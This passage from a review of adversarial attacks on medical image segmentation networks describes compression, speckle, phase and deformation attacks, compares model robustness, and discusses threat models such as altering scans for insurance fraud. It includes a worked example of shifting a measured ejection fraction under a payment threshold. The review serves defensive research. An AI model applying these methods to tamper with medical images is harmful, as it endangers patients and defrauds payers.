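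They explored the settings on UNETR, a network that combines a transformer with convolutions, using abdominal CT scans. Its mean Dice was 74.31% on clean scans, an average that includes the background. With q_max = 20 and 20 steps, wider cubes made the attack far stronger:

| Cube width in voxels | Dice under attack | Perceptual similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.48% | 98.90 |
| 8 | 56.24% | 98.70 |
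| 16 | 41.30% | 98.14 |
| 32 | 32.40% | 97.49 |
| 96 | 28.08% | 96.47 |

The number of table entries is the same in every row, so the attacker has no more numbers to adjust. The likely reason is that waves in a wide cube can span a whole organ. The third dimension matters too. When Hanif and colleagues compressed each slice separately in 8 × 8 squares, Dice was 61.66%, compared with 52.54% for cubes 8 voxels wide. (The second figure is lower than in the table apparently because this comparison left out the similarity penalty.)

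Raising q_max from 10 to 30 lowered Dice from 65.95% to 50.96%. Raising it further to 80 lowered Dice only to 48.76%, but the similarity score fell from 98.33 to 94.50. The runs at 80 must have used larger steps than the published algorithm or more than 20 of them, since an entry that starts at 1 and grows by 1 per step can't exceed 21 after 20 steps.

### Noise that still works when blurred

Medical images contain noise from many sources, such as dirt on an endoscope's lens or a patient's breathing during a CT scan. In the Stabilized Medical Image Attack (SMIA), Qi, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks*, look for a perturbation η whose effect doesn't depend on its finest details. From the second step on, the attack raises

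L(f(x + η), y) − α · L(f(x + η), f(x + W∗η))

The first term, the deviation term, is the ordinary attack loss. In the stabilization term, W∗η is the same perturbation after a Gaussian blur. The minus sign makes the attack favour perturbations that give nearly the same prediction with and without the blur. Qi and colleagues set α to 1, which weights both terms equally. They argue that the stabilization term keeps the steps in a consistent direction and helps the attack escape local optima.

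SMIA resembles an imaging artefact less than any other attack in this section. Its steps follow the sign of the gradient, as in PGD, so it produces pixel noise. It does not model causes of artefacts such as dirt or breathing.

On lung CT scans of COVID-19 patients, Qi and colleagues lowered a U-Net's IoU from 93.57% to 79.18% in ten steps with ε = 0.05, equivalent to a fall in Dice from about 0.97 to 0.88. The deviation term alone lowered the IoU to 83.66%, and adding the stabilization term lowered it by another 4.5 points. PGD lowered the IoU to 83.69%, and DAG only to 90.87%.

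These comparisons may not be fair. If Qi and colleagues kept DAG's original step of half a grey level, ten steps could change a pixel by at most 5 grey levels, whereas an ε of 0.05 allows almost 13. They also report that the perturbations' variance was 0.001 for SMIA and 0.081 for PGD, but the variance can't exceed 0.0025 if no pixel changes by more than 0.05. Either they measured variance on a different scale, or ε was the size of a single step and PGD's steps added up to a much larger change.

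### Speckle and shifted waves in thyroid ultrasound

The attacks above need the network's gradients. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested two attacks that need only the masks it outputs. They used a public Stanford collection of ultrasound clips of 192 thyroid nodules in 167 patients. They trained a U-Net on 140 of the nodules and tested it on 31 from other patients. On the middle frame of each test clip, the network's mean Dice was 0.76 (standard deviation 0.20), so some outlines were poor even without an attack.

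The Structured Speckle Amplification Attack imitates speckle, the grainy pattern that covers every ultrasound image. It generates random noise with a speckle-like distribution, smooths it slightly and multiplies the image by it:

x̂ = x · (1 + a · w · n)

Here n is the noise, a is its strength (between 0.03 and 0.20), and w is a weight that is greatest near the border of the network's current mask. The attack therefore adds most of its noise near where the predicted label changes from nodule to background.

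The Frequency-Domain Ultrasound Attack uses a Fourier transform to describe the whole image as a sum of waves. It then shifts the phase of waves in a middle range of frequencies, which contains much of the tissue's texture. The shifts are random, up to a quarter of a wavelength at the strongest setting. For example, a wave that repeats 40 times across the 256-pixel image has a wavelength of 6.4 pixels, so it moves by at most 1.6 pixels.

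Both attacks draw settings and noise at random, submit each altered image to the network and keep the version with the lowest Dice score, with a limit of 500 queries per image. The search computes Dice against the radiologist's mask, which a real attacker would rarely have, so Dietrich and McShannon call their experiment a stress test. An attacker without that mask would have to push the output away from the network's prediction on the unaltered image instead.

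The speckle attack lowered mean Dice from 0.76 to 0.47, a drop of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.36). The drop on individual images ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. The phase attack lowered mean Dice to 0.65, a drop of 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14).

The phase attack was also easier to see by one measure, SSIM with the original image, which was 0.82 compared with 0.94 for the speckle attack. By another measure, the largest change to a single pixel, the speckle attack was easier to see, at 0.27 (69 grey levels) compared with 0.09 (23 grey levels) for the phase attack. This is probably because the speckle attack makes large changes in a narrow band and leaves most of the image alone, while the phase attack alters texture everywhere. Dietrich and McShannon didn't ask radiologists or sonographers whether they noticed either attack.

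As a baseline, they ran SimBA, a general black-box attack that changes one pixel at a time by 0.05. It lowered Dice by only 0.01, which they take as a sign that attacks designed for ultrasound may be much more effective. The query limit explains much of this result. With 500 queries, SimBA can test at most 500 of the 65,536 pixels, and its reported perturbation size corresponds to about 34 changed pixels per image. Ordinary speckle of the same strength, without any search or focus on the border, would have been a more informative baseline.

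### Three defences without retraining

Dietrich and McShannon then tested three defences that process the image before it enters the network:

- Randomized preprocessing makes five copies, rescales and blurs each by a random amount, and averages the five predictions.
- Denoising applies a fixed blur and then a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood.
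- The stochastic ensemble makes five copies with random shifts, rescaling, blur, noise and brightness, and gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority.

In the table, precision is the share of the pixels the network labels as nodule that belong to the nodule, and recall is the share of the nodule that the network finds. HD95 is in pixels.

| Condition | Dice | Precision | Recall | HD95 |
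|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 32.9 |
| No attack, denoising | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 40.8 |
| Speckle attack | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 47.6 |
| with randomized preprocessing | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 48.3 |
| with denoising | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 49.6 |
| with stochastic ensemble | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 49.1 |
| Phase attack | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 40.9 |
| with randomized preprocessing | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 43.7 |
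| with denoising | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 48.5 |
| with stochastic ensemble | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 43.3 |

All three methods helped against speckle, and denoising recovered the most, about 36% of the lost Dice score. Dietrich and McShannon required a p-value below 0.0083 instead of 0.05 because they made six comparisons. The three p-values for speckle ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0017.

None of the defences significantly improved Dice against the phase attack (p = 0.18 to 0.36). Dietrich and McShannon concluded in their preprint that the defences did not mitigate frequency perturbations, but in the journal version they call the result inconclusive. With 31 images and such small average gains, the test had less than a 5% chance of detecting the effect. For randomized preprocessing, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.07, so the defence may be useless or may recover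 more than half of the Dice lost to the attack.

Dietrich and McShannon also point out that every defence raised recall against the phase attack, and that denoising restored 88% of the lost recall. Most of this gain probably didn't come from undoing the attack, because denoising also made the network mark a larger area on clean images, which raised recall by 0.05 and lowered precision by the same amount. Under the phase attack, denoising raised recall by 0.07 and lowered precision by 0.04. They also say that the attack mainly makes the network miss parts of the nodule, but this doesn't fit the averages, since the attack lowered precision by 0.10 and recall by 0.08.

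On clean images, the defences barely lowered Dice, but denoising increased the boundary error (HD95) from 32.9 to 40.8 pixels. Against speckle, HD95 was also slightly worse with each defence than without one. The defences recovered some of the nodule's area, but these results do not show that they made the outline more accurate at its worst points, which matters if software uses the mask to measure a nodule's diameter. The attacks also did not account for the defences, and an attacker who knew about them could search for changes that survive the blur.

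### Deformed organs

An attacker can also change an image's geometry. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* describes a generator network that learns to alter abdominal CT slices. It outputs a displacement for each pixel, which bends the image, and a smooth change in intensity, similar to a bias field. Penalties keep both small. A discriminator network learns to distinguish altered slices from real ones, and the generator learns to produce slices that the discriminator classifies as real.

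The abstract states that the attack lowers Dice by a "pre-specified amount". What the attacker actually sets is a number ξ in the loss

(ξ − H)²

where H is the cross-entropy between the network's outputs before and after the change, counted only inside the organs. The generator tries to bring H to ξ. A larger ξ usually lowers Dice further, but by very different amounts for different organs.

| Attack on a U-Net | Pancreas | Kidneys | Liver | Spleen |
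|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| ξ = 1 | 70.7% | 90.1% | 59.5% | 37.1% |
| ξ = 2 | 53.6% | 60.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| ξ = 3 | 31.5% | 43.4% | 5.8% | 26.6% |
| ξ = 2, deformation only | 70.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| ξ = 2, intensity only | 68.2% | 88.3% | 50.1% | 46.9% |

By the paper's definition, an attack succeeds if it reduces an organ's Dice score by at least 30% of its original value. The attack does this for all four organs when ξ is 2 or higher. At ξ = 2, the liver's score falls by 84 points and the pancreas's by 26. For the spleen, ξ = 3 does less damage than ξ = 2. The attacker can therefore control roughly how strong the attack is but can't choose a particular Dice score.

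Deformation and intensity changes do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. On the kidneys, deformation alone lowers the score by 13 points and the intensity change alone by 6, but the two together lower it by 35. On the other three organs, the intensity change does more harm than deformation. The paper's explanation is that organs naturally vary in position and shape in the training scans, so the network has learned to handle small deformations.

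### When the old mask is no longer correct

A deformation moves the organ, and the correct mask should move with it. Suppose a kidney fills a square of 30 × 30 pixels and the attack shifts it sideways by 4 pixels. A perfect network would outline the kidney in its new place, but its mask would share only 26 of 30 columns with the old one and get a Dice of 0.87. The generator's loss compares the outputs for the original and altered images without undoing the deformation, and the paper describes no step that moves the expert's masks before scoring. Some of the drop in the kidneys' score from 94.7% to 82.0% under deformation alone may therefore come from correct segmentation of a changed image.

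*Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021), an extension of the bias-field work, avoids this problem. Its method, AdvChain, combines noise, bias fields, shifts, rotations, scaling and smooth deformations in random order. Each deformation comes from a velocity field, which assigns a direction and speed to every point, and pixels follow it for a fixed time. Following the reversed field brings them back, so the deformation has an inverse. For a deformation T, AdvChain compares

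f(x) with T⁻¹(f(T(x)))

The network segments the deformed image, and the program reverses the deformation on the resulting mask before comparing it with the original prediction. Any remaining difference is due to the network's own inconsistency. In the kidney example, the difference would be zero.

Even a correct mask of a deformed scan can harm the patient. If someone edits a scan so that a 20 mm lesion measures 13.5 mm, a network that outlines a 13.5 mm lesion has segmented the image correctly. The patient's record would still wrongly show a partial response, and a radiologist who measured the lesion by hand would get the same number. Such a scan is a forgery rather than an adversarial example, and a more robust network would also reproduce the false diameter.

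Changes in brightness or texture leave the organ in place, so the original mask stays correct as long as the border remains visible. A smooth bias field usually keeps the border visible, but compression may not. In the two-pixel example, a table entry of 20 removed the edge completely. If compression removes a faint lesion, an expert who sees only the altered scan would also leave it out of the mask. SSIM can't show whether the original mask is still correct, because it averages over the image and a small lesion hardly affects the average.

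The speckle attack may remove information from the image as well as mislead the network, because it places noise on the borders of nodules that are often hard to outline anyway. Having radiologists outline the nodules in the altered images, without seeing the originals, would test this directly. If their masks still matched the original masks, the fall in Dice from 0.76 to 0.47 would be the network's error. If their masks shifted too, part of the fall would come from lost information, which no segmentation method could recover from that image.

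## How much accuracy different models lose

Two networks can be equally accurate on clean scans and still differ greatly under attack. In 2018, Paschali and colleagues showed this with three networks that label structures throughout the brain on MRI. The networks differ mainly in their skip connections. SegNet has none, the U-Net has only long ones from encoder to decoder, and the DenseNet also has short ones within each block of layers.

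| Network | Clean Dice | Dice with MRI noise | Mean Dice under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

Paschali and colleagues conclude that skip connections and dense blocks make a network more robust, but their results support this only for the DenseNet, because the U-Net did slightly worse under attack than SegNet. They computed the perturbations with Dense Adversary Generation on separately trained networks of the same three types, and the size of the DenseNet's lead depended on which type they used. In attacks meant to produce an empty mask, perturbations from a SegNet left the DenseNet with a Dice score of 0.600 and SegNet with 0.277, a gap of 0.32. Perturbations from another DenseNet left them with 0.415 and 0.309, a gap of 0.11.

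The averages in the last column also mix different kinds of attack. One was meant to erase every structure, another to relabel a few random pixels, and a third to enlarge a single structure. The third can succeed completely and still leave a high average Dice, because it is meant to keep all other structures unchanged. The experiment used 27 scans, about a fifth of them for testing, so the ranking is based on five or six scans.

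### Size and robustness

Wang and Xu later asked whether networks with more parameters are easier to attack. They trained four U-Net variants to outline the stomach and bowel on abdominal MRI and attacked each with a single FGSM step at ε = 0.009. They ran the attack with different losses, including cross-entropy and their training loss, a sum of Dice loss and focal loss.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean Dice | Attack with cross-entropy | Attack with training loss |
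|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, VGG encoder | 18.4 | 0.751 | 0.406 | 0.577 |
| U-Net, ResNeXt-101 encoder | 95.8 | 0.784 | 0.387 | 0.620 |
| U-Net, EfficientNet-B7 encoder | 67.1 | 0.799 | 0.458 | 0.535 |
| U-Net++, EfficientNet-B7 encoder | 68.2 | 0.802 | 0.375 | 0.471 |

The paper reports a "negligible correlation" between network size and attack success, but four networks are too few to show this. The correlation between the number of parameters and the share of Dice lost works out at 0.41 for cross-entropy and 0.09 for the training loss. With only four networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a strong relationship.

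The ranking also changes with the loss function. Under cross-entropy, the U-Net with the EfficientNet encoder had the smallest relative drop in Dice score (43%). Under the training loss, its score fell by 33%, compared with 21% for the ResNeXt version. Wang and Xu name both EfficientNet models as the most vulnerable, which is true only for some of the loss functions they tried.

Attacking with cross-entropy damaged all four networks more than attacking with the training loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended. The focal part of the training loss probably explains the difference. Focal loss multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class, so the factor for a correct pixel with p = 0.9 is 0.01. The attack therefore concentrates more on pixels that are already wrong than it would with cross-entropy, which is the weakness that SegPGD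 and CosPGD were designed to remove.

### Six volumetric networks on four datasets

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on three-dimensional scans. They trained six networks from scratch on cubes 96 voxels wide:

- UNet and SegResNet use only convolutions.
- UNETR and SwinUNETR combine convolutions with a transformer, whose attention mechanism relates distant parts of the scan to each other.
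- UMamba-B and UMamba-E combine convolutions with Mamba layers, which also cover long distances but process the scan as a sequence. Their cost grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, whereas the cost of attention grows with its square.

Two of the four datasets contain abdominal CT scans. BTCV has 30 scans with 13 organs outlined, and AbdomenCT-1k has 1,112 scans from 12 medical centres with the liver, kidneys, spleen and pancreas outlined. ACDC has 150 MRI scans of the heart. Hecktor has 524 combined CT and PET scans of patients with head and neck cancer, in which experts outlined the main tumour and affected lymph nodes.

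The pixel attacks were FGSM, PGD and CosPGD with a limit of 8/255, and the last two ran for 20 steps. The fourth attack was VAFA, the adversarial compression of Hanif and colleagues, with cubes 32 voxels wide and quantization table entries capped at 30. The main measure is the number of Dice points lost out of 100, which Malik and colleagues call an "attack success rate". The table gives the average loss over the six networks.

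| Dataset | Clean Dice | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | CosPGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 72.5 to 80.8 | 0.7 | 21.9 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 71.4 to 81.1 | 1.3 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 47.1 | 58.7 |
| ACDC | 76.4 to 89.7 | 1.3 | 28.2 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 33.0 |
| Hecktor | 71.6 to 74.7 | 2.3 | 26.8 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 26.7 |

VAFA was the most damaging attack on abdominal CT, while PGD and CosPGD were the most damaging on the heart and on tumours. CosPGD was no more effective than PGD, although it was clearly stronger in its inventors' tests on photographs. This is probably because all the attacks in this benchmark lower Dice directly, and Dice already gives less weight to pixels that are confidently wrong.

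An attack that lowers Dice more does not always raise boundary error (HD95) more. On BTCV, VAFA lowered Dice by 15 points more than PGD did, but it raised HD95 by 65 on average, compared with 75 for PGD. The masks predicted under PGD probably contained more false patches far from the organs, which a clinician would notice.

PGD may have made the networks fail almost completely on Hecktor, even though the loss of 38.9 points looks like its mildest effect. Malik and colleagues, whose team includes Hanif, may have included the background in their average Dice, as Hanif and colleagues did. Hecktor would then have three classes, and a network that found no tumour would score about 33.3%, the average of 100% for the background and 0% for each of the two kinds of tumour. Under the strongest attack, the six networks scored between 33.0% and 34.9%. If the background was included, UNet's average over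 the two tumour classes fell from about 61% to 1%.

### Whether the architecture matters

The benchmark's white-box results give only weak support to its abstract's claim that transformer-based models are the most robust, and no support to its claim that Mamba-based models are the most vulnerable. In the next table, the mean loss is averaged over all four attacks and all four datasets. The last column shows the Dice score each network retained under the most damaging attack on each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

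| Network | Mean clean Dice | Mean loss in points | Share of clean Dice lost | Dice left by the strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 78.0 | 42.5 | 55% | 24.0 |
| SegResNet | 81.5 | 47.0 | 58% | 22.6 |
| UNETR | 73.2 | 34.2 | 47% | 26.6 |
| SwinUNETR | 78.3 | 36.5 | 47% | 26.4 |
| UMamba-B | 80.3 | 43.8 | 55% | 22.7 |
| UMamba-E | 77.1 | 42.4 | 55% | 22.3 |

SegResNet, a convolutional network, lost the most accuracy, and the two Mamba networks lost about as much as UNet. Malik and colleagues say the convolutional networks were the least robust to white-box attacks.

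UNETR lost the fewest points partly because its clean Dice score was the lowest. As a share of clean Dice, it lost as much as SwinUNETR. An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, and after the strongest attacks the networks differ by only about four points. Their Dice scores are then 22% to 27%, too low for any of them to be usable.

The transformers' remaining advantage may come from weak attacks. On BTCV, all six networks lost between 19 and 26 points to a single FGSM step. With twenty steps of PGD, SegResNet's drop grew from 20.9 to 60.7 points, but UNETR's grew only from 21.6 to 24.5. At half the budget, 4/255, SwinUNETR scored 66.4% under PGD and 66.8% under FGSM, so the additional steps made almost no difference.

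The transformers may actually be harder to fool, or their gradients on this dataset may be a poor guide for the attack. UNETR was not robust in general, since VAFA lowered its score by 45.9 points on BTCV and PGD lowered it by 54.1 on ACDC. Longer attacks with restarts and several losses would help to decide between the two explanations. On photographs, such attacks reduced the mean IoU of DDC-AT, a supposedly robust model, to zero.

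Some of the attacks seem to have stopped too early. When Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment with VAFA's table entries capped at 20, images altered to fool UNETR lowered the BTCV scores of four of the other five networks more than attacks computed on those networks themselves. UMamba-B, for instance, scored 68.2% under its own white-box attack and 63.5% on the images altered to fool UNETR. A white-box attack uses the target's own gradients, so a well-run one should do at least as much damage as one computed on another network.

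The limits on PGD and VAFA aren't equivalent. PGD could change any voxel by at most 8 grey levels, while VAFA's cap of 30 probably allows a root-mean-square change of up to 15. VAFA's images were still generally closer to the originals on a perceptual similarity score, except on ACDC. VAFA's larger effect on abdominal CT therefore doesn't show that it would be more effective than PGD under an equivalent limit.

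All these comparisons use one trained network of each type per dataset and have no confidence intervals. Retraining a network from a different random start could change its robustness by several points, so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

### Attacks computed on another network

Malik and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, in which they generated adversarial examples on each of their six networks and tested them on the other five. The table gives the average number of Dice points those five lost on BTCV.

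| Surrogate | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 3.4 | 1.3 | 43.4 |
| SegResNet | 6.2 | 4.4 | 40.3 |
| UNETR | 5.6 | 3.5 | 39.5 |
| SwinUNETR | 5.4 | 3.5 | 47.7 |
| UMamba-B | 6.5 | 4.1 | 42.4 |
| UMamba-E | 4.2 | 1.6 | 31.6 |

PGD images made to attack UNet lowered its accuracy by 43.7 points but lowered the other networks' accuracy by only 1.3, not much more than random noise did. PGD's repeated steps seem to fit the perturbation closely to one network's peculiarities. FGSM, which takes only one step, lowered the other networks' accuracy slightly more than PGD did. VAFA's images lowered the accuracy of every network.

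VAFA's figure of 43.4 depends heavily on the attack's settings. With table entries capped at 20 instead of 30, images computed on UNet caused an average loss of only 11.0 points on BTCV, compared with 49 on AbdomenCT-1k at either cap. VAFA's published algorithm can hardly make use of the higher cap in 20 steps, and raising the cap changed the white-box scores on AbdomenCT-1k and ACDC by less than 3 points. On BTCV, however, UNet's score fell from 56.1% to 19.5%, so some other setting probably changed as well.

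The pattern reverses on Hecktor, where the other networks lost an average of 6 to 10 points on VAFA's images, 5 to 16 on PGD's and 12 to 16 on FGSM's. Both pixel attacks transferred better on this dataset than on the other three, although Malik and colleagues describe a general lack of transfer there. SegResNet lost 25.1 points on images computed on UMamba-B with PGD, more than half of what it lost to a white-box attack on SegResNet itself.

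To find out why VAFA transfers so well, Malik and colleagues split its perturbations into frequencies and added back only some of them. The low frequencies, which change broad areas of the scan, caused most of the damage. For the pixel attacks, fine detail also mattered on AbdomenCT-1k and ACDC. The researchers suggest that broad changes disturb patterns that many networks rely on.

Strong compression may make an image harder for any network to segment. The ACDC results fit this explanation, because the choice of surrogate hardly mattered there. UMamba-E lost between 27.2 and 29.1 points on images computed on other networks and 29.3 on those computed on UMamba-E itself. The benchmark's only control is Gaussian noise, which does not remove edges the way compression does. Compressing the scans with random table entries under the same cap would show how much of the loss comes from the attack's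 search.

The claim about Mamba also comes from the transfer results. On BTCV, UMamba-E lost an average of 55.2 points on VAFA images generated using other networks, and UMamba-B lost 47.9, compared with 25.5 for UNETR. The two Mamba networks also lost the most on AbdomenCT-1k. But on ACDC, UNet lost the most (33.0 points) and SegResNet the least (about 16.5). The claim therefore holds for one attack on abdominal CT, but not for Mamba networks in general.

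### Models that take a prompt

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is promptable, meaning that a user marks the object to outline. Malik and colleagues tested SAM-Med3D, a related model for 3D images that its developers had trained on a large collection of medical scans. They attacked it only with adversarial images computed on the six other networks. Their detailed results don't include scores on unaltered images, but pixel attacks hardly transfer to SAM-Med3D on three of the datasets, so the scores under those attacks are a rough substitute.

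| Dataset | Dice under transferred pixel attacks | Dice under transferred VAFA |
|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 71.6 to 73.3 | 65.2 to 67.4 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 75.5 to 77.2 | 68.0 to 71.6 |
| ACDC | 58.9 to 63.6 | 43.3 to 47.0 |
| Hecktor | 34.8 to 38.3 | 36.3 to 40.0 |

On abdominal CT, VAFA lowered SAM-Med3D's score by about 7 points, far less than the 25 to 57 points that the six networks lost on average. On ACDC, the score fell by about 16 points, the same drop as for SegResNet, which was trained only on ACDC. The low scores on Hecktor suggest that SAM-Med3D outlines these tumours poorly even without an attack.

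Malik and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to training on large datasets. The prompt could also be responsible, because it supplies the organ's location, which the other networks must infer from the altered image. SAM-Med3D was also not tested against perturbations computed from its own gradients. On BTCV, UNet lost 1 to 3 points on PGD images generated with other networks but 43.7 points on those generated with its own gradients, so a small loss under a transfer attack is not evidence that a model would withstand a white-box attack.

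Attacks on promptable models have an additional difficulty, because the attacker doesn't know what prompt the user will give. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, found that a perturbation computed for a click often fails when the user draws a box instead. Their own attack works on the features that SAM computes from the image before it uses the prompt:

1. Set one feature channel to zero and measure how much the mask changes, once for a click and once for a box.
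2. Repeat this for every channel and list the five most influential channels for each type of prompt.
3. Perturb the image, in 20 steps like PGD's, so that the channels on both lists move towards the negative of their original values.

Long and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the IoU between SAM's new and original masks is below 0.5 for both types of prompt. The ranges below cover three sets of everyday photographs.

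| Model | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 6% to 20% | 16% to 36% | 60% to 76% |
| SAM 2 | 2% to 12% | 9% to 19% | 33% to 37% |

With a perturbation limit of 16/255, an attack designed only for click prompts succeeded on SAM in 3% to 11% of cases, and one designed for box prompts succeeded in 36% to 45%. These rates can't be compared with the Dice losses of the volumetric networks, because an attack that lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.6 counts as a failure even though it lowers the Dice score to 0.75.

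SAM 2, the successor to SAM, also segments video. The user marks an object in the first frame, and the model uses stored features of earlier frames to outline the object in later ones. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several attacks designed for SAM against SAM 2 on two sets of videos, with a perturbation limit of 10/255. The DarkSAM attack lowered SAM's segmentation score by 98.25% of its original value, but SAM 2's by only 22.26%.

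SAM 2's memory appears to provide part of this protection. When Zhou and colleagues altered a single frame in the middle of a video, SAM 2 still outlined the object reasonably well, but disturbing the stored features of earlier frames damaged the outline in the current one. They therefore built a single perturbation for all frames and prompts that pushes the features of consecutive frames apart. They report that it clearly outperforms earlier attacks on SAM 2. DarkSAM thus had a small effect partly because it was an older attack poorly suited to the new model.

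Developers can apply SAM 2 to a CT scan by treating its slices as video frames. SAM 2's memory of other slices would then make it harder to change the outline by tampering with one slice. It would help much less against an attacker who can edit the whole file, because they could add the same perturbation to every slice.

There is little medical evidence on promptable models. Both studies of SAM 2 used everyday photographs or videos. Long and colleagues include MedSAM, a version of SAM adapted to medical images, in their results, but they used it only as a method of retraining SAM against attacks and tested it on photographs. The SAM-Med3D experiment used medical scans but included no white-box attack. None of the three studies measures how far an attacker with full access could lower a promptable model's accuracy on medical scans.

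### A U-Net that checks CT image quality

U-Nets also have hospital uses other than producing masks. To find the lowest radiation dose that still gives useful CT images, medical physicists scan phantoms, which are test objects with known contents, and ask people whether they can see faint details. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a U-Net that replaces these human readers. The phantom contains cylinders 3 to 7 mm across that barely stand out from the plastic around them. For each image, the network outputs a confidence score from 0 to 3 that a cylinder is present, and the cylinder's position.

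A single-step attack changed the confidence level in up to 75% of images while the perturbation remained invisible. It moved the predicted position far enough to count as an error in about 25% of images with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. Balli and colleagues conclude that position is more robust than confidence at low perturbation levels. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches over many steps for the smallest change that works, succeeded in 52% of cases for confidence and 55% for position. As with the transformers on BTCV, apparent robustness against one attack may not extend to another.

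These success rates can't be converted into Dice points, because the network doesn't outline anything. A wrong answer could still affect patients indirectly. If the network classifies details lost in noise as visible, a hospital might choose a dose too low for a reliable diagnosis. If it misses details that people can see, patients might receive more radiation than necessary. After adversarial training, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the confidence level in only 7% of cases, with no significant loss of accuracy on clean images.

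## What an attacker would need in a hospital

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, what they know about the network and what they can change. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, point out that without a threat model, developers would have to allow for every conceivable alteration and could not claim that a model is robust. In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker has the network's parameters and can edit the image just before the network processes it, but few people in or around a hospital have both kinds of access.

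### Who would gain from a wrong mask

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argue that fraud is the most likely motive. They report that both white-box and black-box attacks succeeded against classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, collapsed lung and melanoma. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011, by one estimate. Insurers pay according to diagnosis codes, and some providers already choose the codes that pay most. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to respond by requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses. A provider could then obtain that confirmation by imperceptibly altering the image. They also expect regulators to rely more on algorithms to measure how patients respond in drug trials, which would give trial sponsors a similar motive.

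The same motive applies to segmentation masks when payment depends on a measurement taken from them. US Medicare, for example, generally pays for a preventive implantable defibrillator only if the patient's ejection fraction is 35% or less. Suppose a patient's left ventricle holds 200 ml when full and 124 ml after it contracts, which gives an ejection fraction of 38%. If the network measures the contracted volume as 132 ml, the result is 34% and the patient qualifies. In a spherical cavity, that error moves the outline by about 0.65 mm, and the Dice score is still 0.97.

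The attacks themselves apply less well to segmentation. A classifier with two answers has only one wrong answer, so an untargeted attack on a healthy retina produces the diagnosis a dishonest provider wants. A segmentation network can be wrong in countless ways, nearly all of them useless for fraud. The provider needs an outline that is wrong in a profitable direction by a believable amount, which requires a targeted attack. An untargeted attack would suit someone who wants to disrupt a hospital or discredit a product. Dong and colleagues mention terrorism and unfair competition as possible motives, though they too consider financial gain the biggest incentive.

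### Where someone could alter the scan

A scanner reconstructs an image from raw measurements and sends it to the hospital's image archive. The archive or a routing program passes it to a server that runs the segmentation network, either in the hospital or in a vendor's cloud. The server then sends the mask to the archive or a planning program. An attacker could alter the scan at any stage before the segmentation network receives it.

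An attacker could even interfere before an image exists. Dong and colleagues describe an attack by Byra and colleagues that changes the settings an ultrasound machine uses to reconstruct images. In another study, researchers disturbed the raw data of an MRI scan or rotated the scan slightly. These attacks targeted classification and image reconstruction rather than segmentation masks.

*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) distinguishes insiders, who already work with the images, from outsiders, who would have to break in. As evidence that outsiders are a realistic concern, it cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Strangers could view those images, but an attacker also needs permission to change a scan and must do so before the network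 processes it.

Hospitals often have no reliable way to notice such a change. Finlayson and colleagues write that US healthcare has no shared method for checking that a message has arrived unaltered, and that hospital software is slow and expensive to update. In 2013, most US hospitals still coded diseases with a system published in 1978. A digital signature added at the scanner would reveal any later edit, even of a single grey level. It would not help against someone who alters the data before signing, or against a provider who operates the scanner and sends the file to an insurer.

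In practice, software also resizes the image and rescales its intensities before the network receives it. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, like most experimenters, assume that the altered image goes straight into the network. Dietrich and McShannon, for instance, reduced thyroid ultrasound images of 802 × 1054 pixels to 256 × 256, so each pixel the network received summarized about 13 in the original. Fine noise added to the original would partly average out. An attacker can allow for this, but only by knowing how the software resizes images.

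### How much the attacker knows about the network

Dong and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker besides white-box and black-box. A grey-box attacker has access to the network's parameters only while training a second network, the generator, which can then produce adversarial examples without that access. A former employee of the vendor could be in this position. A "no-box" attacker can't query the network and has to rely on transfer from a surrogate.

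Mercolli and colleagues consider white-box attacks unlikely in medicine because vendors of commercial software disclose little about it. This reason applies less to products based on public models. Anyone can download the parameters of MedSAM or SAM-Med3D, so a hospital that used either without retraining it would give every attacker white-box access.

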